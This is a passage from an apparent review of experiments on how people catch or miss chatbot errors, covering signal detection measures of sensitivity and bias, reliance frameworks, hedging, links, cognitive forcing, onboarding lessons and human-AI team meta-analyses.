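In either design, researchers can seed errors so that they know which answers a careful reader should reject. But seeded errors may be easier or harder to spot than a model's natural ones, and they are usually far more common. In their 2024 study, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues avoided the difference in difficulty by having people label errors that models had made.

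Software can also log what participants copy, click and open. Logs can record visits to other websites that participants would forget to mention in a questionnaire, but not what they understood from a page or whether they compared the answer with something they already knew.

### Sensitivity and bias

The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that people reject, or 100% minus the over-reliance rate. It can rise because people get better at spotting errors or because they get more suspicious of all answers. Signal detection theory separates these two causes.

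Signal detection theory assumes that every answer causes the reader some doubt, and that she rejects an answer when her doubt exceeds a threshold. Wrong answers cause more doubt on average, but some right answers cause more doubt than some wrong ones. *Sensitivity* is the difference between the average doubt for wrong answers and for right answers, measured in standard deviations. *Bias* is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages.

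Both follow from two quantities in the taxpayer's decision rule, the share of wrong answers rejected (*d*) and the share of right answers rejected (*f*):

sensitivity = z(d) − z(f)

bias = −½ [z(d) + z(f)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A sensitivity of 0 means a person rejects right and wrong answers equally often. A positive bias means the person leans toward accepting answers.

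### Four in five wrong answers accepted

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people in a university laboratory seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

The researchers gave 238 of the participants a chatbot, which they could open or ignore. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. Participants opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones.

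The checkers rejected 20.2% of wrong answers and 7.3% of right ones. Their sensitivity was about 0.6, and their bias was about 1.1, which means they leaned strongly toward accepting answers. This sensitivity corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.67 on the scale used for confidence scores.

These values are approximate because they come from rates pooled over many people and puzzles. Suppose two people each have a sensitivity of 1. One is trusting and rejects 16% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones. The other is suspicious and rejects 84% of wrong answers and 50% of right ones. Pooling their rates gives a sensitivity of only 0.64.

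Some participants who "followed" the chatbot's wrong answer would have given it anyway, since people without the chatbot got only 45.8% of the puzzles right. But the chatbot's wrong answers clearly did harm. The group that had the chatbot got 31.5% of the puzzles right when it was wrong and 71.0% when it was right. These figures include puzzles on which participants did not open the chatbot. They imply that participants got about 45% of those puzzles right, much like the people who had no chatbot, so there is little sign that people opened it mainly when they were stuck.

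Following the chatbot was reasonable on average. Although half of its answers were wrong, people who had it got about 51% of the puzzles right, five percentage points more than those who didn't.

Shaw and Nave ran two more experiments, mostly online. In one, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the other, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates using the formulas.

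| Group | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.62 | 1.14 |
| Second, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Second, 30 seconds | 27.7% | 32.6% | −0.14 | 0.52 |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Third, payment and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.22 | 0.81 |

People's sensitivity evidently isn't fixed at 0.6. It was lower in the later groups that worked under ordinary conditions, and people given 30 seconds couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones at all. Payment and feedback together roughly quadrupled sensitivity. Those participants rejected more wrong answers and fewer right ones, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious. The experiment can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback.

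### The same rates with fewer errors

Suppose people check 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and perform at the rates from the first experiment. They would reject about 10 of the wrong answers and 69 of the 950 right ones. About 40 errors would get through, and only about one in eight rejected answers would be wrong.

Rejecting answers on instinct would be slightly worse for the taxpayer than accepting them all. When 5% of answers are wrong, accepting everything costs her an average of $10 per answer. If she does the work by hand for each answer she rejects, the average is $10.36, because she spends $30 on each of the 69 right answers she rejects.

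Her doubts are more useful if she treats them only as a reason to check the agency's website. If she makes that $5 check only on the answers she doubts, her average cost is $9.13, also less than the $9.63 for checking every answer. This assumes that checking the website is as likely to reveal the errors she doubts as the ones she doesn't.

### Relying too much or on the wrong answers

Researchers calculate over-reliance and under-reliance rates in hindsight, based on whether each answer turned out to be right. But if an answer has a 95% chance of being right and the alternative is much worse, accepting it is sensible, even on the one occasion in 20 when it turns out to be wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points to a related contradiction in the research. When people with an AI system do worse than the system alone, they seem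 to rely on it too little. Yet in several such experiments, most of the losses came from accepting wrong advice, which is usually defined as over-reliance.

Their framework compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how likely each side is to be right. It starts with the *reliance level*, the share of cases in which a person follows the AI when the AI's answer differs from her own. The framework then uses four scores:

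- the *baseline*, from always following the AI or always following oneself, whichever is better;
- the *benchmark*, from the ideal decision-maker's choices;
- the *constrained benchmark*, from an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI as often as the real person does;
- the person's actual score.

The *reliance loss* is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, measured as the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark. The *discrimination loss* is the loss from following it on the wrong occasions, measured as the gap between the constrained benchmark and the actual score. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline.

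Suppose the taxpayer and her chatbot disagree on 100 questions, and exactly one of them is right each time. The chatbot is right on 90% of the 60 federal questions and 25% of the 40 state ones. If she always follows it, she gets 64 right answers. Ideally, she would follow it only on the federal questions and get 84.

| What she does | Reliance level | Right answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
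|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows it on federal questions only | 60% | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows it on all federal and half of state questions | 80% | 74 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Follows it on a random 60% of questions | 60% | 53 | 0 | 1.56 |

In the last row, she follows the chatbot exactly as often as she should and still does worse than if she had always followed it. She needs to know that it is weak on state questions, and a warning to trust it less would not help her.

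Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments, all with AI systems that predate today's chatbots. In one, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law-school entrance test with an AI's help. Most of the loss in performance came from participants misjudging which questions to follow the AI on. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made participants rely on the AI too much. Participants did follow it somewhat too often, but this accounted for very little of the loss.

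The size of that loss is uncertain because almost every question is unique, which makes it hard to estimate how well an ideal decision-maker would do. The main estimate is too high because it assumes the ideal decision-maker could have predicted the outcomes in the data from the questions. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate that groups similar questions.

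The framework also requires the person's own answer for comparison. Shaw and Nave never asked for one before participants opened the chatbot, so their results can be used to calculate sensitivity but not discrimination loss. Readers also can't tell from a sensitivity of 0.6 whether people ignored clues in the answers or had few clues to use.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A user who doesn't know the answer can also decline to give one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know*", studied this choice in five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The model that gave the advice, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got such questions wrong.

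The table shows how often people declined to answer. In the paid groups, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | No AI, unpaid | AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, live chatbot | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b, stored answers | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, people also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
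| 3, payment reminder at each question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4, advice appeared automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

When people weren't paid, those with AI advice were right 9.2% of the time in the last three experiments, compared with 27.5% for those without it. In the experiment that measured confidence, those with advice rated theirs at 75.9 out of 100 on average, compared with 29.6 for those without it. Payment made people request advice less often and raised the accuracy of those who had it, from 11% to 16% in the third experiment, for example. But even with payment, people with advice declined to answer far less often than people without AI.

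By the rates in the third experiment, paid participants with AI lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for those without AI.

The researchers chose the questions because the model fails them, so the results can't show how often AI advice misleads people in ordinary use. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered most of the same questions correctly, although all three failed the hardest one. Participants didn't know that the advice was usually wrong, which weakens Marcoccia and colleagues' argument that following such advice can't have been sensible delegation. Under the payment rule, answering makes sense for anyone who thinks the advice is more likely right than wrong, and a chatbot's general record could easily give that impression. In the unpaid groups, wrong answers carried no penalty.

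Because people were assigned to groups at random, the drop in accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2% means that the advice replaced many answers they would have got right by themselves, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge. Paid and unpaid participants saw the same advice, so the paid group's higher accuracy must have come from how they used it. People evidently had some ability to resist bad advice but didn't use it when nothing was at stake.

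### What people do before they accept an error

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* looked for signs of over-reliance while people were still working. Its 77 participants ranked survival equipment, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each task. They used a chatbot that gave answers with planted errors, including 11 in the article task and 20 in the travel task, and defended those errors if questioned. The researchers recorded clicks, scrolling and typing, then used software to group similar stretches of activity.

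Five patterns stood out:

- People who kept many errors copied whole paragraphs, often five or six times a minute, and didn't edit them. People who kept few copied less and revised what they pasted.
- People who kept few errors tended to read the task carefully before they turned to the chatbot.
- In the ranking task, heavily reliant people went back to the chatbot for each item. Others read its reply once and then made the ranking themselves.
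- Heavily reliant people moved quickly to large blocks of text, while others made small corrections to particular phrases.
- A few people hesitated and questioned the chatbot, but ended up accepting its answer.

The link between copying and over-reliance comes partly from how the study measured over-reliance. In the article and travel tasks, the researchers counted errors left in the final text, and anyone who pastes a whole paragraph also pastes its errors. Some people may have noticed an error but had no time to fix it. The patterns also came from small groups, with only nine people in the last one, and the study had too little data to predict who would miss an error. The hesitant participants are still worth noting because they took their doubts to the chatbot that had made the error. One said they explained the disagreement to the chatbot and were convinced by it.

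*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, each with an answer from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Participants could check the answers by clicking a button next to the chatbot, which opened a web search. A browser extension logged every page they visited.

Of the 199 people, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never opened any. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open any. People were not detectably more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one. The choice to check therefore had a sensitivity of about zero, though the check itself might have been good.

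Opening more ordinary websites didn't predict better accuracy, either. This may be because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources conflict, such as when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. Someone checking a tax deadline would have a clearer source. People who consulted other AI tools more than average were more accurate, but individuals were no more accurate on questions where they consulted these tools more than usual. The difference may therefore come from the kind of person who consults more tools rather than from the tools themselves.

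Some factors changed how readily people accepted answers without making them better at spotting errors. When participants thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, they were much less likely to agree with its answer, whether it was right or wrong. A warm, enthusiastic chatbot style roughly doubled the odds of agreement for both right and wrong answers. Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers because only that result was statistically significant, but the two estimates are almost the same size. In signal detection theory terms, warmth seems to have changed people's bias, meaning their overall tendency to agree.

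The sample probably overrepresents people who are comfortable being watched, because most people invited left when they learned about the browser extension. Some who stayed may also have used a separate window to avoid the extension.

Records of real conversations avoid the artificial setting of an experiment, but they don't show which answers were wrong. In the 489,283 exchanges that Biswas and Lin analysed, users questioned 28.7% of the checkable answers they replied to. If 100 of every 1,000 such answers were wrong, the 287 that users questioned could include all 100 errors or none of them, and the records would look the same. The 28.7% therefore can't be compared with the 20.2% of wrong answers that Shaw and Nave's participants rejected.

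Questioning was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most skeptical tenth of conversations with at least five replies to checkable answers, users questioned more than 70% of those answers. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help or information than when they wanted help with writing. The concentration could reflect users' habits, as in the browser study, or a run of bad answers. A language model sorted the replies into categories. In a sample, a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of its "checking" and "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many such replies it missed.

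### When errors become rare

Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) raises the worry that people might stop checking facts as AI becomes more accurate. Signal detection theory predicts that a sensible person would check somewhat less, even if she remains just as good at spotting errors.

The taxpayer loses $30 when she rejects a right answer and saves $170 when she rejects a wrong one. Suppose her sensitivity stays at 0.62, she knows how common errors are, she always sets the best threshold, and she can only accept an answer or do the task by hand. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers.

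| Wrong answers | Share of wrong answers rejected | Share of right answers rejected | Wrong answers used | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 81% | 60% | 38 | $26.90 |
| 100 | 33% | 15% | 67 | $18.29 |
| 50 | 5% | 1% | 47 | $9.91 |

As wrong answers become rarer, she catches a much smaller share of them, but her costs fall because she does much less work by hand. The number of wrong answers she uses rises before it falls, so a company that counted only those might conclude that the improvement from 200 to 100 wrong answers had made things worse. A company that measured her catch rate when errors were common would greatly overestimate it once they were rare.

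Older research on visual search suggests that people behave roughly this way. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools among other objects, a task similar to screening luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues traced the effect mainly to a change in bias, not sensitivity. Spotting a tool in a picture is quite different from spotting a false deadline in a fluent paragraph, so these figures don't transfer to chatbots, although the direction of the effect may.

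The evidence on language models is thinner. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the model's good record made students significantly more likely to give in to a wrong argument only if they had received feedback. Shaw and Nave's first experiment gave no feedback, and participants' confidence didn't fall significantly as they faced more wrong answers. In the browser study, whether the chatbot's first answer was right made no significant difference to later decisions. People may therefore respond to the rarity of errors only when they have some way of knowing about it, such as feedback or the chatbot's reputation.

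Errors were more common in all of these experiments than they are with a good chatbot. Half of the answers were wrong in Shaw and Nave's experiments and in the browser study, and nearly all were wrong in the film experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right.

Testing whether people catch rare wrong answers would require many participants. If 2% of answers are wrong and each person sees seven, about 87% of participants will see no wrong answers. To observe 100 decisions about wrong answers, researchers would need about 700 people, compared with about 30 if half of the answers were wrong. Showing each person hundreds of answers would reduce the number of people needed, but participants might then miss errors because they are tired rather than because errors are rare.

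## What helps people check better

A good aid improves people's sensitivity, which is their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, instead of only making them more cautious. If a chatbot put "this may well be wrong" under every reply, users would probably catch more errors, but they would also reject more right answers.

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish between suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and deciding whether to use it. An aid can help at any of these steps. Nearly all of the studies they reviewed measured the final decision, but few measured suspicion directly. A trial may therefore show that an aid changed what people did without showing why.

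### Making a check cheaper

A link to the tax agency's notice reduces the effort the taxpayer needs to check the answer, *c*. It may also raise the share of errors she catches, *d*, if it takes her to this year's page. An explanation might also help by giving her reasons she can test, but a model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and links on 308 Americans. Each person answered eight factual questions with two options, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta suggested an answer to each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Its reply came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked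 them not to search the web themselves. The sensitivity figures in the last column below are approximate because they are calculated from pooled rates.

| Theta's reply included | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.3 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.2 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.2 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.1 |

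Two of the values are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links helped people accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. When a reply had both an explanation and links, people accepted wrong answers almost as often as when it had neither. This matters because chatbots rarely give an answer without explaining it.

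Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When people did open one, they accepted 63% of wrong answers and 82% of right ones, compared with 76% and 75% when they had links but didn't open them. They also took about twice as long. People chose whether to click, so part of this difference may come from the kind of person who clicks. The conditions were also favourable, because the links led to real and relevant pages, which a chatbot's links don't always do.

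*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when people do open the supporting material. Its 162 participants judged 15 details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. On average, 30% of the details were errors the researchers had planted. One group could open the full article, another the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third an explanation from what the researchers described as a different AI. The other rates in this table follow from the published averages for accuracy and acceptance.

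| Material | Time per correct judgement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity | Bias toward accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 91% | 26% | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 84% | 19% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 98% | 60% | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The paragraphs saved more than a quarter of the time with little loss of sensitivity, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The explanation saved more time, but people who read it missed more than half of the errors. These figures suggest that their sensitivity was not much lower, but that they were much more inclined to accept answers. That conclusion is shaky because it depends on the tiny share of right answers they rejected. If they had rejected 5% instead of 2%, their sensitivity would have been 1.4.

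The explanations were at a disadvantage because Irons and colleagues told the model to justify each answer, although it sometimes objected to a wrong one anyway. A model told to look for mistakes might help people more. For short facts, the three groups were about equally accurate, but for lists and summaries, people with the full article did better than people with the explanation. A paragraph or two can confirm a location but may leave out something that a summary should have included.

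A button that starts a check also reduces the effort. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people each sent one question to a supposed health assistant. The assistant always gave false information, for example that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. People found it more credible when it was more conversational.

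Some participants also saw a warning icon, some had an optional button for checking the claim against evidence, and some had to click such a button before they could go on. Nearly half of those with the optional button used it. Trust fell only among people who clicked, so the icon alone didn't lower it. Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether the button helped people tell true claims from false ones.

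### Signalling doubt

A user with 20 answers may want to know which to check first. A chatbot can help by hedging its low-confidence answers, but the exact wording strongly affects how people respond. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% of those that began "I'm pretty certain it's". Developers who treat "sure" and "certain" as synonyms could therefore change users' behavior a good deal without meaning to.

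A 2024 experiment with 404 people tested how an AI's hedges affected people's accuracy on yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could use any resources they liked. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems like". The third group saw no hedges. People without the AI got 74% of the questions right. Those with the AI got 64% when they saw no hedges, 68% with impersonal hedges and 73% with first-person hedges. Only the improvement from first-person hedges was statistically significant.

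The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others. Hedging should therefore only have made people more cautious about those answers, which is roughly what happened. In the first-person group, hedging raised people's accuracy from 44% to 52% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92% to 89% when the AI was right, so sensitivity stayed at about 1.3. Impersonal hedges lowered sensitivity from about 1.2 to 0.9.

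But people in the first-person group also did better when the AI gave a wrong answer *without* a hedge, getting 44% of those questions right compared with 33% in the group that never saw hedges. Seeing some doubt may have made them more careful in general. They reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. People without the AI searched for 93% of the questions, which probably explains why they did best. Steyvers and colleagues found that a hedge that matches the model's actual confidence also helps people tell which answers to doubt.

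Highlighting is more specific because it marks the doubtful words within an answer. Bo and colleagues coloured words that the model had given a low probability. They compared this with a standing disclaimer telling people to verify the information, and with an "implicit answer", which gave the reasoning but left people to work out the conclusion. The table shows results for law-school entrance test questions, and includes only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. The last column is the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice.

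| Aid | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Sensitivity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 56% | 0.3 | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.7 | 1.62 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.4 | 1.35 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 0.5 | 1.54 |

Highlighting mostly made people more cautious. They followed both good and bad advice less often, and found the chatbot less accurate and less helpful. They also spent longer on the highlighted advice without using it much better. A low word probability may only mean that the model could have phrased the same fact differently, so the colours can mark the wrong words.

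The disclaimer did best and was the only aid that significantly improved the ratio, though only just. This is odd, because the disclaimer was the same for every answer, so it can only have worked by making people think harder about the advice. No aid significantly improved the ratio on the other task, estimating the number of beans in a jar from photographs. With three aids and two tasks, one barely significant result could easily be luck.

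Other evidence gives little reason to expect disclaimers to help much. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the aids they reviewed. In one of the studies they covered, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Bo and colleagues themselves expect that people would learn to ignore a disclaimer on every reply.

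A contradiction in a model's explanation may also reveal an error. In the experiment with Theta, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the share is only about half by the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with such contradictions, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. None of the right answers came with a contradiction, so Kim and colleagues couldn't test whether people would also reject a right answer because its explanation contradicted itself. Since people still accepted most of the wrong answers with contradictions, software that points out contradictions might catch errors that readers overlook.

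### Slowing acceptance

Users who think about a question before seeing the chatbot's answer have something to compare it with. Designers can encourage this by delaying the answer or by asking users for their own first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) calls such devices *cognitive forcing functions*, and much of the later work on chatbots builds on it. Its participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong.

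When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, people who saw an ordinary explanation followed the suggestion 64% of the time. With forcing, they followed it 48% of the time, and the share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. Across all questions, though, they found it 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without. Those figures imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. Forcing changed behavior more on wrong suggestions than on right ones, which suggests some gain in sensitivity. But right suggestions were three times as common, so the drop in accuracy on them nearly cancelled the improvement on wrong ones.

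Even with forcing, people who saw the AI's wrong answers did worse on those questions than people working alone, who found the right ingredient 49% of the time.

The implicit answers in the experiment by Bo and colleagues show another drawback. On the bean jars, people had to do the last step of the calculation to find out what the chatbot recommended. Relative to their time on the question, they spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who got it in full. With implicit answers, 67% of people moved at least slightly toward good advice, compared with 91% without them. Some probably decided that the calculation was too much trouble and kept their own estimate.

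When a delay reduces over-reliance, it often increases under-reliance, because it gives the user no new information about the answer. If she uses the time to recall a fact or redo a calculation, she may get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Otherwise, she can only become more suspicious of every answer. Extra effort also makes ignoring the chatbot more attractive, whether or not it is right.

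More caution is still useful if errors are common enough. In the experiment on threatened animals, people with the three paragraphs were much more cautious than people with the AI explanation, but about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose again that a wrong date costs the taxpayer $200 and working it out by hand costs her $30. If 30% of the answers were wrong, her average cost per answer would be about $22 if she behaved like the people with the paragraphs and $40 if she behaved like those with the explanation, not counting reading time. If only 5% were wrong, the costs would be $7.66 and $7.11, because the extra caution would lose her more on rejected right answers than it saved on caught errors. So the aid that does best in an experiment with many seeded errors may not be the best one for a chatbot that is rarely wrong.

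Slowing people down may be more useful if they get evidence to read in the meantime. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for food scientists that shows what the system has retrieved from a database before it reveals the answer. Six researchers tried it, and some traced a questionable answer back to the evidence or noticed that the database was missing something they knew. With so few users and no comparison group, the study can't show how much the design improved their judgement. Lee and colleagues also found that users of any such tool can't notice a fact is missing from the retrieved evidence if they don't know it themselves. For example, a taxpayer who reads the agency's general deadline before seeing the chatbot's answer could still overlook an exception that neither mentions.

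### Teaching users where the model fails

Teaching people a model's weak spots should improve their sensitivity, provided that the weak spots exist and people can recognise them. For example, someone who knows that a chatbot is weak on state taxes can reserve her suspicion for answers on that topic.

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) automated lessons on when to rely on an AI. Their software looks for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little, and a language model describes each group in plain words, such as "driving on a clear and uncongested highway during the night". The user first tries an example from the group and finds out whether she and the AI were right. She then sees the rule, how well people and the AI do on such cases, and more examples. At the end, she repeats the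 lessons she got wrong.

In the first trial, people judged whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light, with help from an image-recognition system. Those who had taken the lessons were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for those who had only read a general description of the system. They also worked faster. Telling people case by case whether to rely on the AI, without lessons, didn't help significantly.

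The second trial used exam questions and GPT-3.5, and the lessons made no difference. People scored 74.4% with the lessons and 75.0% without them. Without the model, people scored 52.8%, so knowing that it was weak on a question often wouldn't have helped them find a better answer. GPT-3.5's explanations also sometimes included a statement that it couldn't answer, which warned even people who hadn't had the lessons.

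Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, suspected that accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They repeated the exam lessons with 20 people, but asked them only whether they would use the model for each question. After the lessons, 18 of the 20 were better at anticipating when the model would fail. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Practice may account for some of the improvement, because they saw the same questions both times and there was no untaught group for comparison.

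The lessons also misled people in some subjects. Accuracy at anticipating the model's failures rose from 13% to 87% for global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. People seem to have applied rules to questions the rules didn't clearly cover. Some of the rules were probably poor to begin with. When Stringham and colleagues tested the software on weak spots they already knew about, its descriptions matched those spots only moderately well. Giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common usually worked better.

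None of these trials taught people about one model and then tested them on its successor, but there is evidence that what people learn would soon be out of date. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each one required and looked for skills where a model got at least a third of the problems wrong. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. If a user had learned to distrust GPT-3.5 on those five skills, at least four of the five rules would be out of date after a switch to GPT-4o, and an accurate new rule would still miss nearly nine tenths of GPT-4o's errors.

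If her rules are outdated, the taxpayer may keep checking state questions that the new model answers well, while accepting answers on a subject where it has become worse. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend that developers tell users about changes to a model so that users can adjust their expectations. She would then at least know to test her rules again, though a notice that named the affected subjects would be more useful.

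Lessons in how to question any chatbot might stay useful longer, because they don't depend on one model's weaknesses. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students who had attended a workshop were about 15 percentage points less likely than others to accept a suggested prompt for a science task, mainly because they turned down more of the vague ones. When they accepted a vague prompt, they asked follow-up questions more often than the other students.

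The evidence that the workshop also made students better at judging answers is less clear. All students judged answers more accurately when the prompt was specific, and the workshop widened that difference. This could mean that students got better at judging answers to specific prompts, or that they got worse at judging answers to vague ones.

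## People and models tested together

A taxpayer may get better at catching her chatbot's mistakes and still do worse than if she had copied all its answers. To detect this, researchers have to compare three scores on the same questions: the person's alone, the model's alone, and the person's with the model's help.

Suppose a woman gets 60 of 100 tax questions right by herself, a chatbot gets 85, and she gets 78 when she uses it. The chatbot helped her get 18 more right, but she would have gotten another seven right if she had accepted all its answers. Researchers who didn't test the chatbot alone would see only the gain.

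Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) name each comparison in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*. *Human augmentation* means the person with the AI system outperforms the person alone. *Human-AI synergy* means the pair outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. If H, A and T are the scores of the person, the AI and the two together, augmentation is T > H and synergy is T > max(H, A). The taxpayer example shows augmentation without synergy, because the pair outperforms the person alone but not the AI alone.

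Whether augmentation or synergy matters more depends on whether the system could be used alone. It can't be if the law requires a person to make the decision, so augmentation is the relevant test in that case. Synergy is more relevant to someone who is free to accept every answer without reading it.

### Averages over many experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported scores for people alone, AI alone and people with AI. The experiments measured performance in different ways, so the researchers divided each difference in performance by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 on this scale is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23.

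| Experiments | Comparisons | Pair against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 |
| Person stronger alone | 121 | +0.46 |
| Choosing between options or giving a number | 336 | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other content | 34 | +0.19 |

The result for creative tasks is not reliably different from zero, though it is reliably better than the result for decisions.

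A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to follow the AI. They cite an experiment in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI when spotting fake hotel reviews, and 81% alone and 90% with it when identifying birds. The explanation is plausible, but the AI's mistakes about birds may also have been easier to see.

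Very little of this research concerned language models. The search for studies ended seven months after the release of ChatGPT, and early experiments with generative AI tended not to report how the AI performed alone.

An October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI. AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 comparisons from 420 peer-reviewed papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). The second figure rests on just 171 comparisons, because most experiments still leave out the AI's score when working alone. An AI auditor found no wrong numbers in a sample of 30 papers, but a sample that small still allows for mistakes in up to about 10% of papers. Because peer review takes time, many of the models were probably out of date when the papers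 appeared.

The experiments varied so much that neither average predicts well how a pair will do in any particular use. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This pattern may be useful, but it could be a coincidence, because the researchers tested many patterns without correcting for the number of tests. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that divided the task this way. In one of them, an AI classified the images it was predicted to classify better than a person and passed the rest to a person. Together they got 84% right, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone.

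### Medical advice for the public

The trial by Bean and colleagues, released as a preprint in 2025 and published in a journal in February 2026, also had a group without a chatbot. People in this group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the one run by Britain's National Health Service. Each of the other three groups had a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). Each of the four groups gave 600 responses to the ten medical scenarios.

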